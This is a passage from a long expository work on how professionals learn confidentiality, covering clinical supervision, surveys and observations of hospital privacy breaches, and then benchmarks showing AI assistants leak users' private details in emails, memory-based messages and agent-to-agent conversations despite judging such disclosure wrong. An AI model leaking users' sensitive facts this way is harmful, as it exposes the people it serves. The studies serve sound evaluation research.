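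Discretion has this problem in an extreme form. A student who has learned by watching seniors may have seen a doctor decide not to mention something fifty times without noticing once. The theory suggests roughly the following steps, applied here to the girl who throws away her lunch:

- The senior demonstrates. She talks to the girl while the student watches, and later, behind a closed door, explains why she didn't ask about food in front of the mother and what she left out of the letter home.
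- The senior coaches. The student leads the next interview, and the senior gives hints and corrects mistakes.
- The senior provides temporary support, which educators call scaffolding. She might deal with the mother herself or give the student a card listing the exceptions to confidentiality.
- The senior withdraws the support. The card goes first, and eventually the senior stays outside.

The student also has to explain her own reasoning, compare a recording of herself with one of an expert, and finally tackle problems that nobody has set up for her. Putting reasons into words is meant to turn tacit knowledge into something a learner can use elsewhere. But if Polanyi was right, the senior can't fully explain her own judgement, and the reasons she gives may be a tidy story made up afterwards. Students should therefore watch several seniors and notice where their explanations conflict.

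The evidence for the theory comes mainly from schools. In one method, a teacher and a few children take turns questioning each other about a paragraph and summarising it, and the teacher helps less as they improve. In a pilot study, poor readers' scores on comprehension tests rose from 15 to 85 per cent after about twenty sessions. Six months later their scores had fallen to 60 per cent, but one session brought them back to 85. Reading comprehension is much easier to score than discretion, but the quick recovery suggests that the Melbourne doctors, whose explanations of confidentiality had slipped, might have needed only another short refresher.

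### Graded responsibility

Someone must decide when the senior can leave the room. In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed making that decision separately for each piece of work. He called such a piece of work an entrustable professional activity, meaning a task that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee has shown she can do it unsupervised. "Good communication" doesn't qualify, because it is a quality and not a task. Interviewing a teenager alone does. The usual scale has five levels:

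| Level | What the trainee may do | Example: a private talk with a teenager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | Listens while the senior explains confidentiality |
| 2 | Act with the supervisor in the room | Explains it herself; the senior steps in if she promises too much |
| 3 | Act with the supervisor close by | Sees the girl alone and fetches the senior if she mentions self-harm |
| 4 | Act unsupervised | Decides what, if anything, the parents need to know |
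| 5 | Supervise others | Sits in on a junior's first attempt |

The butlers who begin on cruise ships and the reporters who begin with minor accidents also work up to sensitive matters. But under ten Cate's scale, someone has to take responsibility for each promotion, and a trainee can be at level 4 for one task and level 2 for another.

The biggest step for discretion is from level 2 to level 3, because the supervisor no longer hears the conversation and depends on the trainee to recognise a problem and fetch her. So ten Cate and others who work on these decisions want supervisors to consider a trainee's honesty, reliability and awareness of their limits as well as their skill. A trainee who often asks for help may be safer to leave alone than a more fluent one who never does.

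The scale suits tasks with a beginning and an end. A supervisor cannot certify that a trainee has finished learning not to gossip, because opportunities to gossip keep arising. The supervisor can only form an impression from small things, such as how the trainee talks about last week's patients.

### What supervisors see and what trainees hide

Trainee therapists usually see clients without a supervisor in the room. Typically once a week, they go over the work with their supervisor, an experienced therapist, using notes or recordings.

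Suppose a trainee is treating a couple. The wife mentions in a separate meeting that she has applied for a job in another city and hasn't told her husband. At the next joint session, the trainee asks the husband how he would feel about moving. The trainee's notes say "explored plans for the future", and she may believe that this is what happened. On the recording, the supervisor hears the question and then a long silence from the wife. The supervisor can stop the recording there and ask the trainee what she was thinking just before she asked the question.

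Recordings are therefore much better than notes for catching mistakes that the trainee didn't notice. But the recorder is off when she chats to the receptionist or tells her flatmate about her day, so the supervisor knows only what she chooses to tell him about those conversations.

Trainees often withhold things from their supervisors. Ladany and colleagues (1996) asked 108 trainee therapists what they had kept from theirs, and 97.2 per cent had withheld something. The most common subjects were bad feelings about the supervisor, personal problems, clinical mistakes and worries about being assessed. Trainees usually just didn't bring the matter up, most often because they thought it unimportant, although some found it too personal or didn't get on with the supervisor. Cook, Welfare and Jones report that 60 to 97.2 per cent of trainees withheld something across three studies, including this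 one.

The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts even trainees who withheld only something minor, such as finding their supervisor boring. Žvelc and Žvelc, in *Supervisees’ experience of non-disclosure in psychotherapy supervision*, report that Ladany's group thought it could even be healthy to leave out personal matters, because nobody can discuss everything in an hour. Hiding a clinical mistake goes beyond this ordinary reticence into over-withholding, and it may harm the client. The survey may also miss some of the worst cases, because trainees can't list mistakes they never noticed.

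Cook, Welfare and Romero point to an obvious reason for the silence. Supervisors encourage trainees to raise whatever matters most for their development, then use what they hear to decide whether to pass them. A trainee who admits that she let slip a client's name at dinner may get good advice but also a bad mark. If she says nothing, she learns to use discretion to protect herself rather than the client, and her supervisor, unaware of the problem, may trust her with more difficult clients sooner.

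The trainees in Ladany's study had often told someone else, usually another trainee, what they kept from their supervisor. If the matter concerned a client, a friend with no role in the treatment could hear about it while the supervisor, who was responsible for putting it right, did not.

Supervisors can make trainees less likely to hide their mistakes. They can choose which recording to hear instead of letting the trainee pick her best session, and they can ask directly about conversations outside the sessions. Describing their own mistakes probably also helps, as does having someone else do the grading. A training clinic that separates advice from assessment will hear about more mistakes, but it may then pass a trainee whose adviser knows she isn't ready.

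### Telling secrets in order to learn to keep them

Trainees are learning to keep confidences, but supervision requires them to repeat to a supervisor what they were told in confidence. The wife in the couple told only the trainee about the job, and by the end of the week the supervisor knows too.

Whether this is a leak depends on what the wife expects. Under the American Psychological Association's code, if a supervisor is legally responsible for the treatment, the client must be told at the outset that the therapist is a trainee and who the supervisor is. Psychologists also need permission before recording a session. In Nissenbaum's terms, the supervisor becomes an expected recipient, like the radiographer who needs to know that Ana is pregnant.

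Clients give this consent before they know what they will say, and someone who can afford only a training clinic may not feel free to refuse. A trainee can ask for consent again after a painful session, offer to switch off the recorder, and say who will listen and when the clinic will delete the file.

Consent to share material with one supervisor doesn't cover sharing it with a seminar of twelve students. The association's code lets psychologists use confidential material in teaching if they take reasonable steps to disguise the person, have written consent, or have legal authority. The trainee could turn the couple into two business partners, one of whom is secretly looking for another job. This keeps the problem of the secret but removes the marriage, which may be what made the trainee blurt out her question. If she changes only the names and the city, another student who knows the couple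 may recognise them. Changing such details also does little to disguise a recording, because people recognise voices.

The supervisor usually needs the true story, but not all of it. He has to know that the wife is hiding a job application, but probably not the name of the firm. He can tell quite a lot about the trainee's discretion from which details she volunteers. When someone is in danger, though, he needs real names. If a client has threatened to kill someone, for example, the supervisor may have to help decide whether to warn the victim or call the police.

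## What practitioners know and what observers catch them doing

A supervisor knows about only the conversations that a trainee records or reports, and many practitioners have no supervisor once they qualify. Researchers studying discretion at work have therefore either asked practitioners about it or listened to them. They have found that most practitioners know the duty of confidentiality in outline, but many break it, often without noticing.

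### Judging cases on paper

The simplest test is to describe a disclosure and ask whether it was wrong. *Avoidable breaches of confidentiality* (Elger and Harding, 2005) reports a study that gave six such cases to 311 students of medicine, dentistry and law in Geneva after a two-hour class on confidentiality. In one case, a doctor tells his family about a politician's illness. In another, someone at a dinner party tells a lawyer about police violence against a patient. Neither patient has consented. The students scored each case from 0 (no violation) to 3 (serious violation), and the researchers compared their scores with those of three professors of criminal law.

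The professors found a violation in all six cases and gave an average score of 2.7. The students' average was 1.3. There were only two cases in which more than 90 per cent of them saw any violation, and 88 per cent thought that one to three of the cases involved none. They had particular trouble when a colleague, the police or someone from the courts asked for the information. A student who would never gossip about a patient may not think of answering a police officer's question as a disclosure.

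This doesn't show that the class failed, because the students took no test beforehand. The professors' scores are also a debatable standard. A student who gives 1 to a case that the professors gave 3 has spotted the violation but disagrees about how much it matters. A bigger weakness is that all six cases were violations, so someone who objected to every disclosure would have recognised them all.

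About 500 Geneva doctors judged seven similar cases, and in most their answers resembled the students'. In one case, somebody steals a purse in a waiting room and the doctor gives the police a list of his patients. Community doctors were more likely than hospital doctors or students to object to this, perhaps because they could picture their own waiting rooms.

In *Factors influencing attitudes towards medical confidentiality among Swiss physicians*, ethics teaching and years of experience were each associated with better answers, but only on one case or a few. Doctors' answers to the different cases were also only loosely related. Cronbach's α, which approaches 1 when people who do well on one question also do well on the others, was below 0.6, though a short test tends to lower it. A doctor who spots one kind of violation may therefore miss another. Recognising a leak looks more like a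 set of separately learned skills than a single ability that one good course might improve everywhere, which is a reason for teachers to use many different cases.

Knowledge may also stop growing early. Among 409 Brazilian medical students in the first four years of their degree, first-years did worst on problem cases, but third- and fourth-years did no better than second-years. Each year was a different group of students, so the comparison doesn't track anyone's progress.

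### What practitioners admit

A few surveys have asked people about both the rules and their own behaviour. *The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality* (Beltran-Aroca, Ruiz-Montero and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 245 final-year medical students across Spain. Of these, 91 per cent knew that the duty of confidentiality covers patients' records, and 89 per cent knew that it continues after a patient dies. Yet 59 per cent had used a staff member's login to open electronic records, which a national protocol bars students from accessing. The survey also found that 43 per cent had photocopies of patients' reports outside the hospital, with names or other identifying details still on them. Only about a tenth of the students with copies said that the patients had agreed.

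Knowing a rule is weak evidence that a person or an AI assistant will follow it. Students who answered the privacy and confidentiality questions correctly were no less likely to have such copies, at least by any margin a survey of this size could detect. Men were more likely than women to describe the duty correctly and also to have borrowed a login, though the second difference was barely significant.

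Some of these breaches seem to come from how students are taught rather than from carelessness. Students can hardly learn how an illness develops without reading the patient's record. British students who belong to the team treating a patient may read it without asking, and by 2016 nearly all American teaching centres gave students access. Somebody had to lend the Spanish students a password, so some of their seniors apparently thought the rule they broke was impractical. The researchers thought that doctors had probably supplied the photocopies too, which would make the photocopies part of the hidden curriculum. Tutors also seem to tolerate students who don't wear name tags, which show patients that the person at the bedside is a student. Of the 123 students who admitted they didn't always wear one, 90 per cent said this had no bad consequences with their tutor.

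Qualified therapists have made similar admissions. For *Ethics of Practice*, Pope, Tabachnick and Keith-Spiegel (1987) asked 1,000 American psychologists who practised therapy how often they engaged in each of 83 kinds of behaviour and whether they thought it ethical. Of the 456 who replied, about 62 per cent said they had unintentionally disclosed confidential information at some time. Three quarters had discussed clients with friends without naming them, and 8 per cent had used the client's name.

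The psychologists did 79 of the 83 behaviours less often than they considered them acceptable. The four exceptions were unintentional disclosures, the two kinds of talk with friends, and working outside one's competence. The comparison is a little strange for accidents, which nobody chooses, but talking to friends is a choice. A third of the psychologists called it unquestionably unethical even without names, and 76 per cent had talked to friends in this way, so at least 9 per cent had done something they considered always wrong. They may have changed their minds since, or they may have wanted to tell someone about a hard day.

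They had no such difficulty with the exceptions to confidentiality. Most had broken it at least once because a client was suicidal or homicidal, or to report child abuse, and hardly anyone thought this unethical. Warning a potential victim is obviously an ethical decision, but it is easy to answer a friend's question about work without thinking.

When Pope and colleagues asked what best guided psychologists' practice, informal contact with colleagues came first, very slightly ahead of the profession's ethical principles and internships. Laws and published research came last. This ranking fits the fieldwork on apprenticeship.

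Surveys like these probably underestimate how much people leak, because people forget slips or never notice them, and they like to look good even in an anonymous survey. But the figures could also be too high, because people who worry about privacy may be keener to answer questions about it. Fewer than 7 per cent of the Spanish students in that year completed the questionnaire. The answers are also hard to turn into a rate, because a psychologist who let one name slip in thirty years and another who does it every year might both tick "rarely".

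### What observers overhear

An observer does not have to rely on anyone's memory or honesty. In *Elevator talk* (Ubel, Zell and colleagues, 1995), four observers rode the lifts of five American hospitals. They overheard 39 inappropriate remarks on 36 (13.9 per cent) of the 259 trips when staff had a chance to talk.

Only 18 of the remarks broke a patient's confidentiality, about seven for every hundred trips, though people often quote that percentage as if it measured leaks. In ten others, staff talked about themselves in ways that raised doubts about their ability or willingness to give good care. Most of the rest criticised the hospital or insulted patients. These other remarks are failures of reticence. A nurse who says in a crowded lift that she is too tired to think straight reveals nobody's secrets, but a visitor who hears her may be on his way to see one of her patients.

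The largest study of this kind took place in a 1,197-bed hospital in Córdoba, Spain. For *Confidentiality breaches in clinical practice*, Beltran-Aroca, Girela-Lopez and colleagues (2016) recruited 99 senior medical students to record breaches during their ordinary placements over four academic years. The researchers trained them with a checklist of common breaches and told them to note anything else that seemed wrong. The students signed a promise not to reveal the study to the staff who taught them, because staff who knew about it might have behaved better (the Hawthorne effect).

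In 33,157 hours, they recorded 520 breaches:

520 ÷ 33,157 ≈ 0.016 breaches an hour

That is roughly one every 64 hours. (The paper gives 62.5 because it rounds the rate first.) In 55 per cent of the breaches, staff looked up or passed on information they shouldn't have, for example by discussing one patient in front of another. Another 34 per cent involved careless handling of records, such as leaving folders open on a counter or in a locker room. The remaining 11 per cent resulted from problems with the building or poor organisation, such as surgeons having to talk to families in a corridor because they had nowhere else. More than a third of the breaches happened in corridors, lifts and other public places.

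The researchers thought that most breaches were unintentional, but a few clearly were not. Some staff looked up acquaintances who were not their patients, and one doctor told a drug company's representative about a psychiatric patient at the door of an examination room. They classed more than half of the breaches as severe, but their definition covered almost any disclosure of clinical details to someone outside the patient's care. It would include a doctor mentioning a patient's hip replacement to a colleague who was not involved in treating that patient.

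In an American study published in 1997, Mlinek and Pierce recorded between 3 and 24 breaches an hour in the treatment areas of an emergency department, at least 190 times the Córdoba rate. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Mlinek and Pierce chose places where breaches were likely and counted a wide range of things they could overhear or see, while the Córdoba students observed wherever they were placed.

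| Who counted | Where | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues | Lifts in five hospitals | Remarks that broke confidentiality | 7 per 100 trips |
| Mlinek and Pierce | Treatment areas of an emergency department | Patient information that they could hear or see | 3 to 24 an hour |
| Beltran-Aroca and colleagues | Many departments of one hospital | Breaches that students noticed on placement | 1 every 64 hours |
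| British hospitals themselves | 55 hospital trusts | Incidents that the trusts recorded | About 1 a week per trust |

The last row comes from the medical magazine *Pulse*, which obtained the figures under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the blogger Dissent (2013), the 55 trusts recorded 2,337 breaches and losses of data in one year and 2,805 in the next, a rise of 20 per cent. Staff may have become more careless or better at reporting. At the Córdoba rate, one observer watching around the clock would note about 137 breaches a year, while the average trust recorded 51 for its whole staff. The countries and definitions differ, but hospitals evidently don't hear about most of the breaches an attentive student would notice.

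The observers' judgement also affects who gets the blame. About half of the people responsible for the Córdoba breaches were doctors, but the student observers spent most of their time with doctors. Only seven of the 650 people responsible were students, which is hard to reconcile with the 43 per cent of Spanish students who later admitted to having identifiable copies. The observers may have overlooked what their friends did, or not thought of a photocopy as a breach. They may also have become used to corridor talk by their fifth or sixth year.

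The communication researchers Maria Brann and Marifran Mattson listened in an American hospital's corridors, lifts, waiting rooms and cafeteria, and interviewed 51 patients. According to Relias Media's *Hallway talk can violate HIPAA privacy rule*, they most often heard breaches in casual conversation between employees at workstations or over lunch. One receptionist spoke to insurance companies on speakerphone. Observers in public places can't hear what staff say at home, but many of the patients interviewed had friends or relatives who worked in health care and told them stories about other patients. Most of these patients excused this because the storyteller was careful not to give too many details.

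Brann did the fieldwork in 2000, before the US federal health privacy rule took effect in 2003. She doubted the rule would have made much difference, as Purdue News reported, but she had no later observations to compare.

Researchers can also create the situation themselves, so that they know in advance what the right response is. In Britain, callers telephoned 45 family doctors' receptions, asked for the addresses or telephone numbers of 51 patients, and obtained them for 50. *Operational security failure* (2008), a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, states that staff asked for proof of identity only once. The callers' own account, quoted in *Patients' attitudes to the summary care record* (2008), is less damning. Nobody asked for any information or verification in more than a third of the calls, which implies that in the others the receptionist asked something and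 accepted the answer. The receptionists probably all knew that they shouldn't give patients' details to strangers, but a confident caller who seems to work in health care doesn't sound like a stranger.

Training can help staff detect callers who give a false reason for asking. The Cambridge engineer Ross Anderson recalled on Light Blue Touchpaper that he and his colleagues taught staff at one health authority to do this in 1996, and the staff found 30 such callers a week. There is no count from before the training, but many of these callers presumably got what they wanted then.

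Like the Geneva cases, all these counts covered leaks and left out facts that staff wrongly kept back.

### Warnings and sanctions

Hospital software can log every time someone opens an electronic record, so researchers can measure this kind of conduct without sending anyone to listen. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) uses such a log from a large American teaching hospital. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system flagged 444 staff who had opened the record of a patient they weren't treating and had no permission to look up. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night and sent nothing to the other 225. The email said that the hospital had identified them as having opened a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy.

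By the end of July, 4 of the 219 who received the email had done it again (2 per cent), compared with 90 of the 225 who did not (40 per cent). The paper reports this as 95 per cent effectiveness:

1 − (4 ÷ 219) ÷ (90 ÷ 225) ≈ 0.95

This is a very large effect for one email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so punishment itself can't explain the effect, though fear of punishment can.

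The result is impressive, but the report of the trial has flaws. Its title calls the trial non-randomised, while the text states that the hospital chose the recipients at random and doesn't explain how. The statistical methods include a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different paper. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to records. These problems probably couldn't turn a small effect into a gap between 2 and 40 per cent, but another hospital should repeat the trial.

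The email reminded staff of the rule and also revealed that the hospital could see what they did. The reminder probably mattered less.

The medical staff almost certainly knew they weren't free to look up anyone they liked. A third group, given a general reminder that didn't mention the log, would have helped separate the two explanations.

Of the 326 repeat violations by staff who received no email, 313 involved the same patient as the first time. These staff were mostly checking on one person, perhaps a relative or a colleague, rather than browsing. A nurse who received the email and still wanted to know how her sister-in-law was doing could have asked a friend on the ward or borrowed a login, as the Spanish students did, and the log would not have recorded a violation under her name. The trial also can't show whether the email made anyone hesitate to open a record they needed for work.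 Another problem with the trial is that the hospital watched 326 further violations of patients' privacy without stepping in.

Monitoring also finds people who misunderstand the rule. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Preventing health privacy breaches* describes a hospital that investigated suspicious activity on one patient's chart. Its audit found that a doctor had opened nearly 4,000 charts of patients not under the doctor's care, from a remote workstation outside working hours. The doctor was reading them for education and thought this was allowed. A clear explanation on the first day might have prevented this, but without the audit the hospital might never have learned of the misunderstanding.

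Some hospitals back up their monitoring with graduated penalties. Relias Media's *Buttoning loose lips focus of privacy campaign* describes an American medical centre where an employee who looks at her own record without following the procedure gets a verbal warning and instruction. A further breach can bring a written warning and counselling. Anyone who opens a patient's record without authority and shares its contents is automatically dismissed. The hospital has dismissed people but publishes no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the penalties work.

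A penalty deters roughly in proportion to its severity multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Staff who open a patient's record under their own login can be almost certain to be caught, but those who tell a story about a patient in the lift almost never are, so even the threat of dismissal may do little to stop them. The same medical centre put up signs in its lifts and cafeterias, which at least remind people at the right moment. But if sanctions make staff careful only with computers, a hospital could log fewer improper lookups while staff talk about patients in the corridors as much as before.

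### Curtains and walls

Some breaches would continue even if all staff knew the rules and wanted to keep them. In *Keeping medical information safe and confidential*, an Israeli hospital doctor points out that doctors visit twice a day and nurses hand over three times a day, all with another patient in the next bed. The doctor concludes that it is impossible to keep information secret from the people nearby. Staff can lower their voices, but they still have to tell each other and the patient what is wrong.

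The maternity hospital in Cork, Ireland, tried to improve privacy by changing the building. Only curtains separated the five trolley bays in its emergency department, and a woman who had just miscarried might lie beside another in early labour. The hospital replaced the curtains with walled cubicles and moved the nurses' station further away. *Patients' perception of privacy and confidentiality in the emergency department* (Hartigan, Cussen and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys of 75 women before the work and 82 others afterwards. The share who had overheard a conversation about another patient fell from 49 to 9.8 per cent, and the share who thought their privacy adequate rose from 21 to 89 per cent.

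Staff knew what the survey was about and chose which patients to give it to, so they may have picked contented patients or spoken more quietly. The women may also have liked the new rooms so much that they judged everything more kindly. But whether a patient overheard a conversation is a fairly factual question, and walls block sound. There was a similar though smaller improvement in an American emergency department that got rid of its curtained rooms, where the share of patients who overheard staff fell from 36 to 14 per cent, according to Beltran-Aroca and colleagues.

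Another emergency department, described in *Building an ethical environment improves patient privacy and satisfaction*, rearranged its space, controlled who could enter and trained its staff between 2008 and 2010. Combining these changes may well be the best policy, because staff who have private rooms sometimes forget to use them. But the combination makes the case poor evidence about teaching, because nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from the training.

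Walls protect patients' privacy even when the doctor is tired, new or indiscreet, which no course can guarantee. They don't stop staff from telling a story about a patient at dinner or helpfully answering a caller who lies about who they are, and they work only if people close the door and keep their conversations behind it. One woman who visited the Cork department after the renovation could still hear staff at the nurses' station discussing her scan results.

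## Tests of what AI assistants know and what they do

Researchers test AI assistants in much the same two ways as they test doctors. They describe a case and ask what the right response would be, or they give the assistant some work and read what it writes. The second method is far easier with assistants than with hospital staff, because a researcher can run the same task hundreds of times without having to observe anyone in person. Like medical students, assistants tend to do better at answering the questions than at doing the work.

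### Professional cases on paper

*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) presents a test of the first kind, built from 24 professional codes and official standards, including the American Bar Association's rules for lawyers and the General Medical Council's guidance for doctors. Its 107 scenarios cover honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. Most ask about a profession's default rule. The rest mainly describe a situation where an exception applies, or one that resembles an exception but doesn't qualify. Twelve models answered every scenario ten times. A panel of three models judged whether the recommended action matched the codes, and gave half marks for hedging.

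The average score was 95.9 per cent. Medical confidentiality scored lowest of any combination, at 90.6 per cent, while confidentiality in finance scored 97.9. Models rarely made mistakes about exceptions. When they did, they more often followed the default rule despite a valid exception than applied an exception that wasn't valid. In a confidentiality case, the more common mistake would be keeping quiet when the codes allow disclosure.

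The models' stated reasons varied much more than their actions. In 46 per cent of responses they gave the relevant profession's rule, in 42 per cent a general principle and in 11 per cent ordinary moral intuition. The difference may not matter in easy cases, but a model that has learned only that privacy is important cannot identify where an exception begins. The percentages are only a rough guide to what the models have learned, because the reason a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

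The 12 models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both from 2026, as well as much older ones. Larger and newer models did not consistently score higher, though the averages were so high that there was little room for improvement.

Only eight of the scenarios concern medical confidentiality, and no doctor or lawyer checked the answer key. At least one part of the key is debatable. It treats a foreseeable risk of serious harm to the patient as a ground for disclosure, just like a risk to someone else, whereas the General Medical Council's guidance usually lets a competent adult take that risk. A model that follows the guidance could therefore lose marks.

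### Raising the stakes

In a second experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi changed how serious a situation was without changing what the codes required. Suppose a patient asks her doctor not to tell her brother about an operation. In one version she is having a mole removed, and in the other she is having open-heart surgery. The brother is in no danger in either version, so the doctor should say nothing to him.

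On medical confidentiality, 10 of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high, with Gemma 3 27B falling from 92.5 to 30.0 per cent. On honesty towards patients, where the codes require doctors to speak, the models did better when the stakes were high. Llama 3.1 70B scored 8.8 per cent when the information had minor consequences for the patient and 100 per cent when the consequences were serious. In both cases, the models disclosed more when the stakes were higher.

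In the professional codes, seriousness matters only together with other facts, such as who is in danger and whether speaking would help. Many of the models seem to have treated seriousness alone as a reason to speak. An assistant with this habit would keep small secrets but reveal the ones that matter most to people.

The evidence for the habit is fairly weak. The experiment used 144 scenarios, but each situation appeared in eight versions, made by varying three features in two ways (2 × 2 × 2), which implies only 18 underlying situations. Medical confidentiality probably accounts for one or two of them. Ten models are unlikely to have moved in the same direction by chance, but one oddly worded situation could have caused the shift in all of them.

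### From the question to the email

To test whether a model acts on what it knows, researchers need to ask it about a disclosure and then give it a chance to disclose the same information. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with 493 American privacy norms, taken from regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from paid contributors. It describes each norm with Nissenbaum's five parameters. In one example, an assistant writing an email for John shouldn't reveal to his manager that he is talking to a few companies about switching jobs.

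GPT-4 expanded each norm into a short story and then into a record of an agent at work. In John's case, the agent has to write to the manager and has already found a lunch with a recruiter in John's calendar. The record stops just before the agent sends anything. The researchers showed this record to the model they were testing and asked whether sharing the information with the manager would be acceptable. Separately, they had the model write the message from the same record.

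GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent of the questions correctly but leaked the information in 26.4 per cent of its messages. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8 per cent correctly and leaked it in 38.3 per cent. An instruction to protect privacy lowered each leakage rate by less than two percentage points. The agents wrote down a thought before acting, and some mentioned privacy there but leaked the information anyway.

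The correct answer to every question was no, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100 per cent. The Geneva test of medical students had the same weakness. This weakness helps explain why the questions predicted behaviour so badly. Even a low score didn't mean that a model would leak more often. Llama 3 8B answered only 31 per cent of the questions correctly but leaked less often than any other model, at 21 per cent.

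The human surveys also found a gap between knowledge and conduct, but the causes are probably different. Spanish students who borrowed a login wanted to read the records and knew what they were doing. An assistant has no obvious motive of that kind. More likely, it does worse on the email task because it has to notice the sensitive fact among everything else in the calendar, while the question points that fact out. Short ethics training also mostly failed to make people better at noticing.

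These models are long out of date, and the researchers never meant the rates to describe ordinary use. They deliberately wrote vague instructions and put a secret where the agent would come across it. The lasting contribution is the method of giving a model the same facts twice, once as a question and once as a task.

### The same facts in every message

An assistant with persistent memory can leak a fact long after the conversation where it came up. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ten invented people, who have an average of 147 facts each on subjects such as health, money and relationships. The model received all of one person's facts as memories and wrote messages for about 45 purposes. One invented user, Douglas Perry, has mild hypertension. His doctor needs to know this when Perry books a physical examination, but his financial adviser doesn't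 need it to plan his investments.

The test has two scores. In words, they are:

- violations = facts revealed at least once where they did not belong ÷ facts that did not belong in at least one message
- completeness = necessary facts included ÷ necessary facts, averaged over the messages

The first is deliberately harsh, because a single slip in any message counts. GPT-5 revealed 0.1 per cent of a person's facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40. The figure rose to 25.1 per cent when the model wrote every message five times. These are shares of a person's facts, not of messages, so most of the messages could still have revealed nothing inappropriate.

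Some of this growth is simple arithmetic. If a fact has a probability *p* of leaking on each occasion, the chance that it has leaked at least once after *n* occasions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001 and 40 tasks, that is 3.9 per cent, so some of the later tasks must have been more tempting than the first. Repeating everything five times would have left the figure at 9.6 per cent if the same facts had leaked each time, and raised it to about 40 per cent if every fact had been equally likely to leak:

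1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵ ≈ 0.40

The result lies about halfway between the two. Some facts leaked repeatedly and others only occasionally. So a user who asks for a new draft because she dislikes the tone can't assume it will be as discreet as the last one.

GPT-5 also supplied the answer key. The researchers asked it whether each fact was appropriate for each message, ten times each in the role of someone who guards privacy fiercely, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about privacy. They scored only the pairings on which all thirty answers agreed, so any fact GPT-5 leaked in the test was one it had judged inappropriate every time. This is a clearer case of the gap between knowledge and conduct than PrivacyLens, because GPT-5 broke its own standard. Using GPT-5's answers may also have given it an advantage over the other models, which were scored by its standard rather than their own.

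The table gives results for five of the eight models, with every message written five times.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but left out more than half of what its messages needed. GPT-5 beat o3 on both measures, so a model can leak less without withholding more. The models could usually identify the relevant subject but not the relevant details. In a loan application, for example, a model might correctly include financial information but mention a gambling debt along with the salary. Instructions to be careful about privacy didn't fix this, because the models tended to respond by sharing nearly everything or nearly nothing.

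### Two assistants in conversation

An assistant may also have to talk to somebody else's assistant, which can ask follow-up questions. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) turned the CIMemories profiles into 4,410 such conversations and tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. In each conversation, one model acts for a user and the other plays the psychiatrist, landlord or employer the user is dealing with. Leakage here means the percentage of facts inappropriate to disclose that come out in one conversation, so the figures, roughly 1 to 5 per cent, are much lower than in CIMemories.

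Models that told the other side more of what it needed to know generally also leaked more. Llama 3.1 8B shared 26 per cent of the necessary facts and 0.9 per cent of the inappropriate ones, while Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small model that reasons before it answers, shared 41 and 4.0 per cent. Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that the two are fundamentally coupled in current systems is too strong for their results. Llama 3.1 70B shared slightly more of the necessary facts than Qwen3 8B Thinking and leaked about a third less. A prompt explaining contextual integrity also reduced leakage, and models still shared almost as many of the necessary facts. The paper gives the average reduction in leakage as 61 per cent, though its figures for individual models imply a smaller one.

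Part of the link may come from response length, since a model that writes more will include more of everything. Pressure to finish the task matters too. When the prompt stressed that accomplishing the task was of the utmost importance, leakage rose by 39 per cent and completeness by only 17 per cent, even though the same prompt told the models not to share anything private. A junior doctor might face similar pressure on a ward where senior doctors repeat the rule about confidentiality and then complain about how long everything takes.

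Some models leaked more in longer conversations. Qwen3 4B Thinking leaked about 1.6 per cent of the inappropriate facts in a one-turn conversation and 4.9 per cent in six turns, although the rate for the larger Qwen3 8B Thinking hardly changed. Most leaks came in the first turn or two. Changing the model that played the other side made very little difference, but none of these models was trying to extract anything. Someone like the callers who persuaded British receptionists to give out patients' addresses would be a much harder test.

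All seven models are small or old by current standards. Stronger assistants may be better at separating what a task needs from what it doesn't, but size alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites a test of workplace agents in which neither larger models nor deeper reasoning solved the problem.

### Memories that don't belong

Each of these tests involves an outsider who might learn something. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead tests what an assistant says to the user alone, which is closer to reticence. Suppose a man once told his assistant that he was bullied at school, and months later he asks it how to lower his cholesterol. If the assistant replies that changing habits can be hard for someone with his school years behind him, it tells him nothing he didn't know, but it is acting like the doctor at the wedding who mentions a patient's cigarette.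 The combination of memories about education and early life with questions about health had the highest failure rate in the test, at 61 per cent.

The 200 cases of this kind are unusually hard because a search program wrote variations on each case and favoured those that made models fail. People then checked that the selected variations were realistic. Each model answered three times and failed the case if any reply was bad. The median failure rate among the 18 models was 53 per cent, which is a poor guide to how often such failures happen in everyday use. When the researchers swapped memories between cases at random, failures were two to twelve times less common.

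The comparison between models is more informative, particularly because 100 other cases checked whether a model used a memory that it did need.

| Model | Brought in a memory that didn't belong | Missed or only partly used a relevant one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 looks the most discreet judged by the first column alone, but many users would probably prefer Claude Opus 4.5, which almost always used a memory when it mattered. The first column is also the stricter test, because a model had three chances to fail there and only one in the second. Letting a model reason before answering lowered the first kind of failure from 62 to 50 per cent for Kimi K2 but raised it from 76 to 91 per cent for Qwen3 235B.

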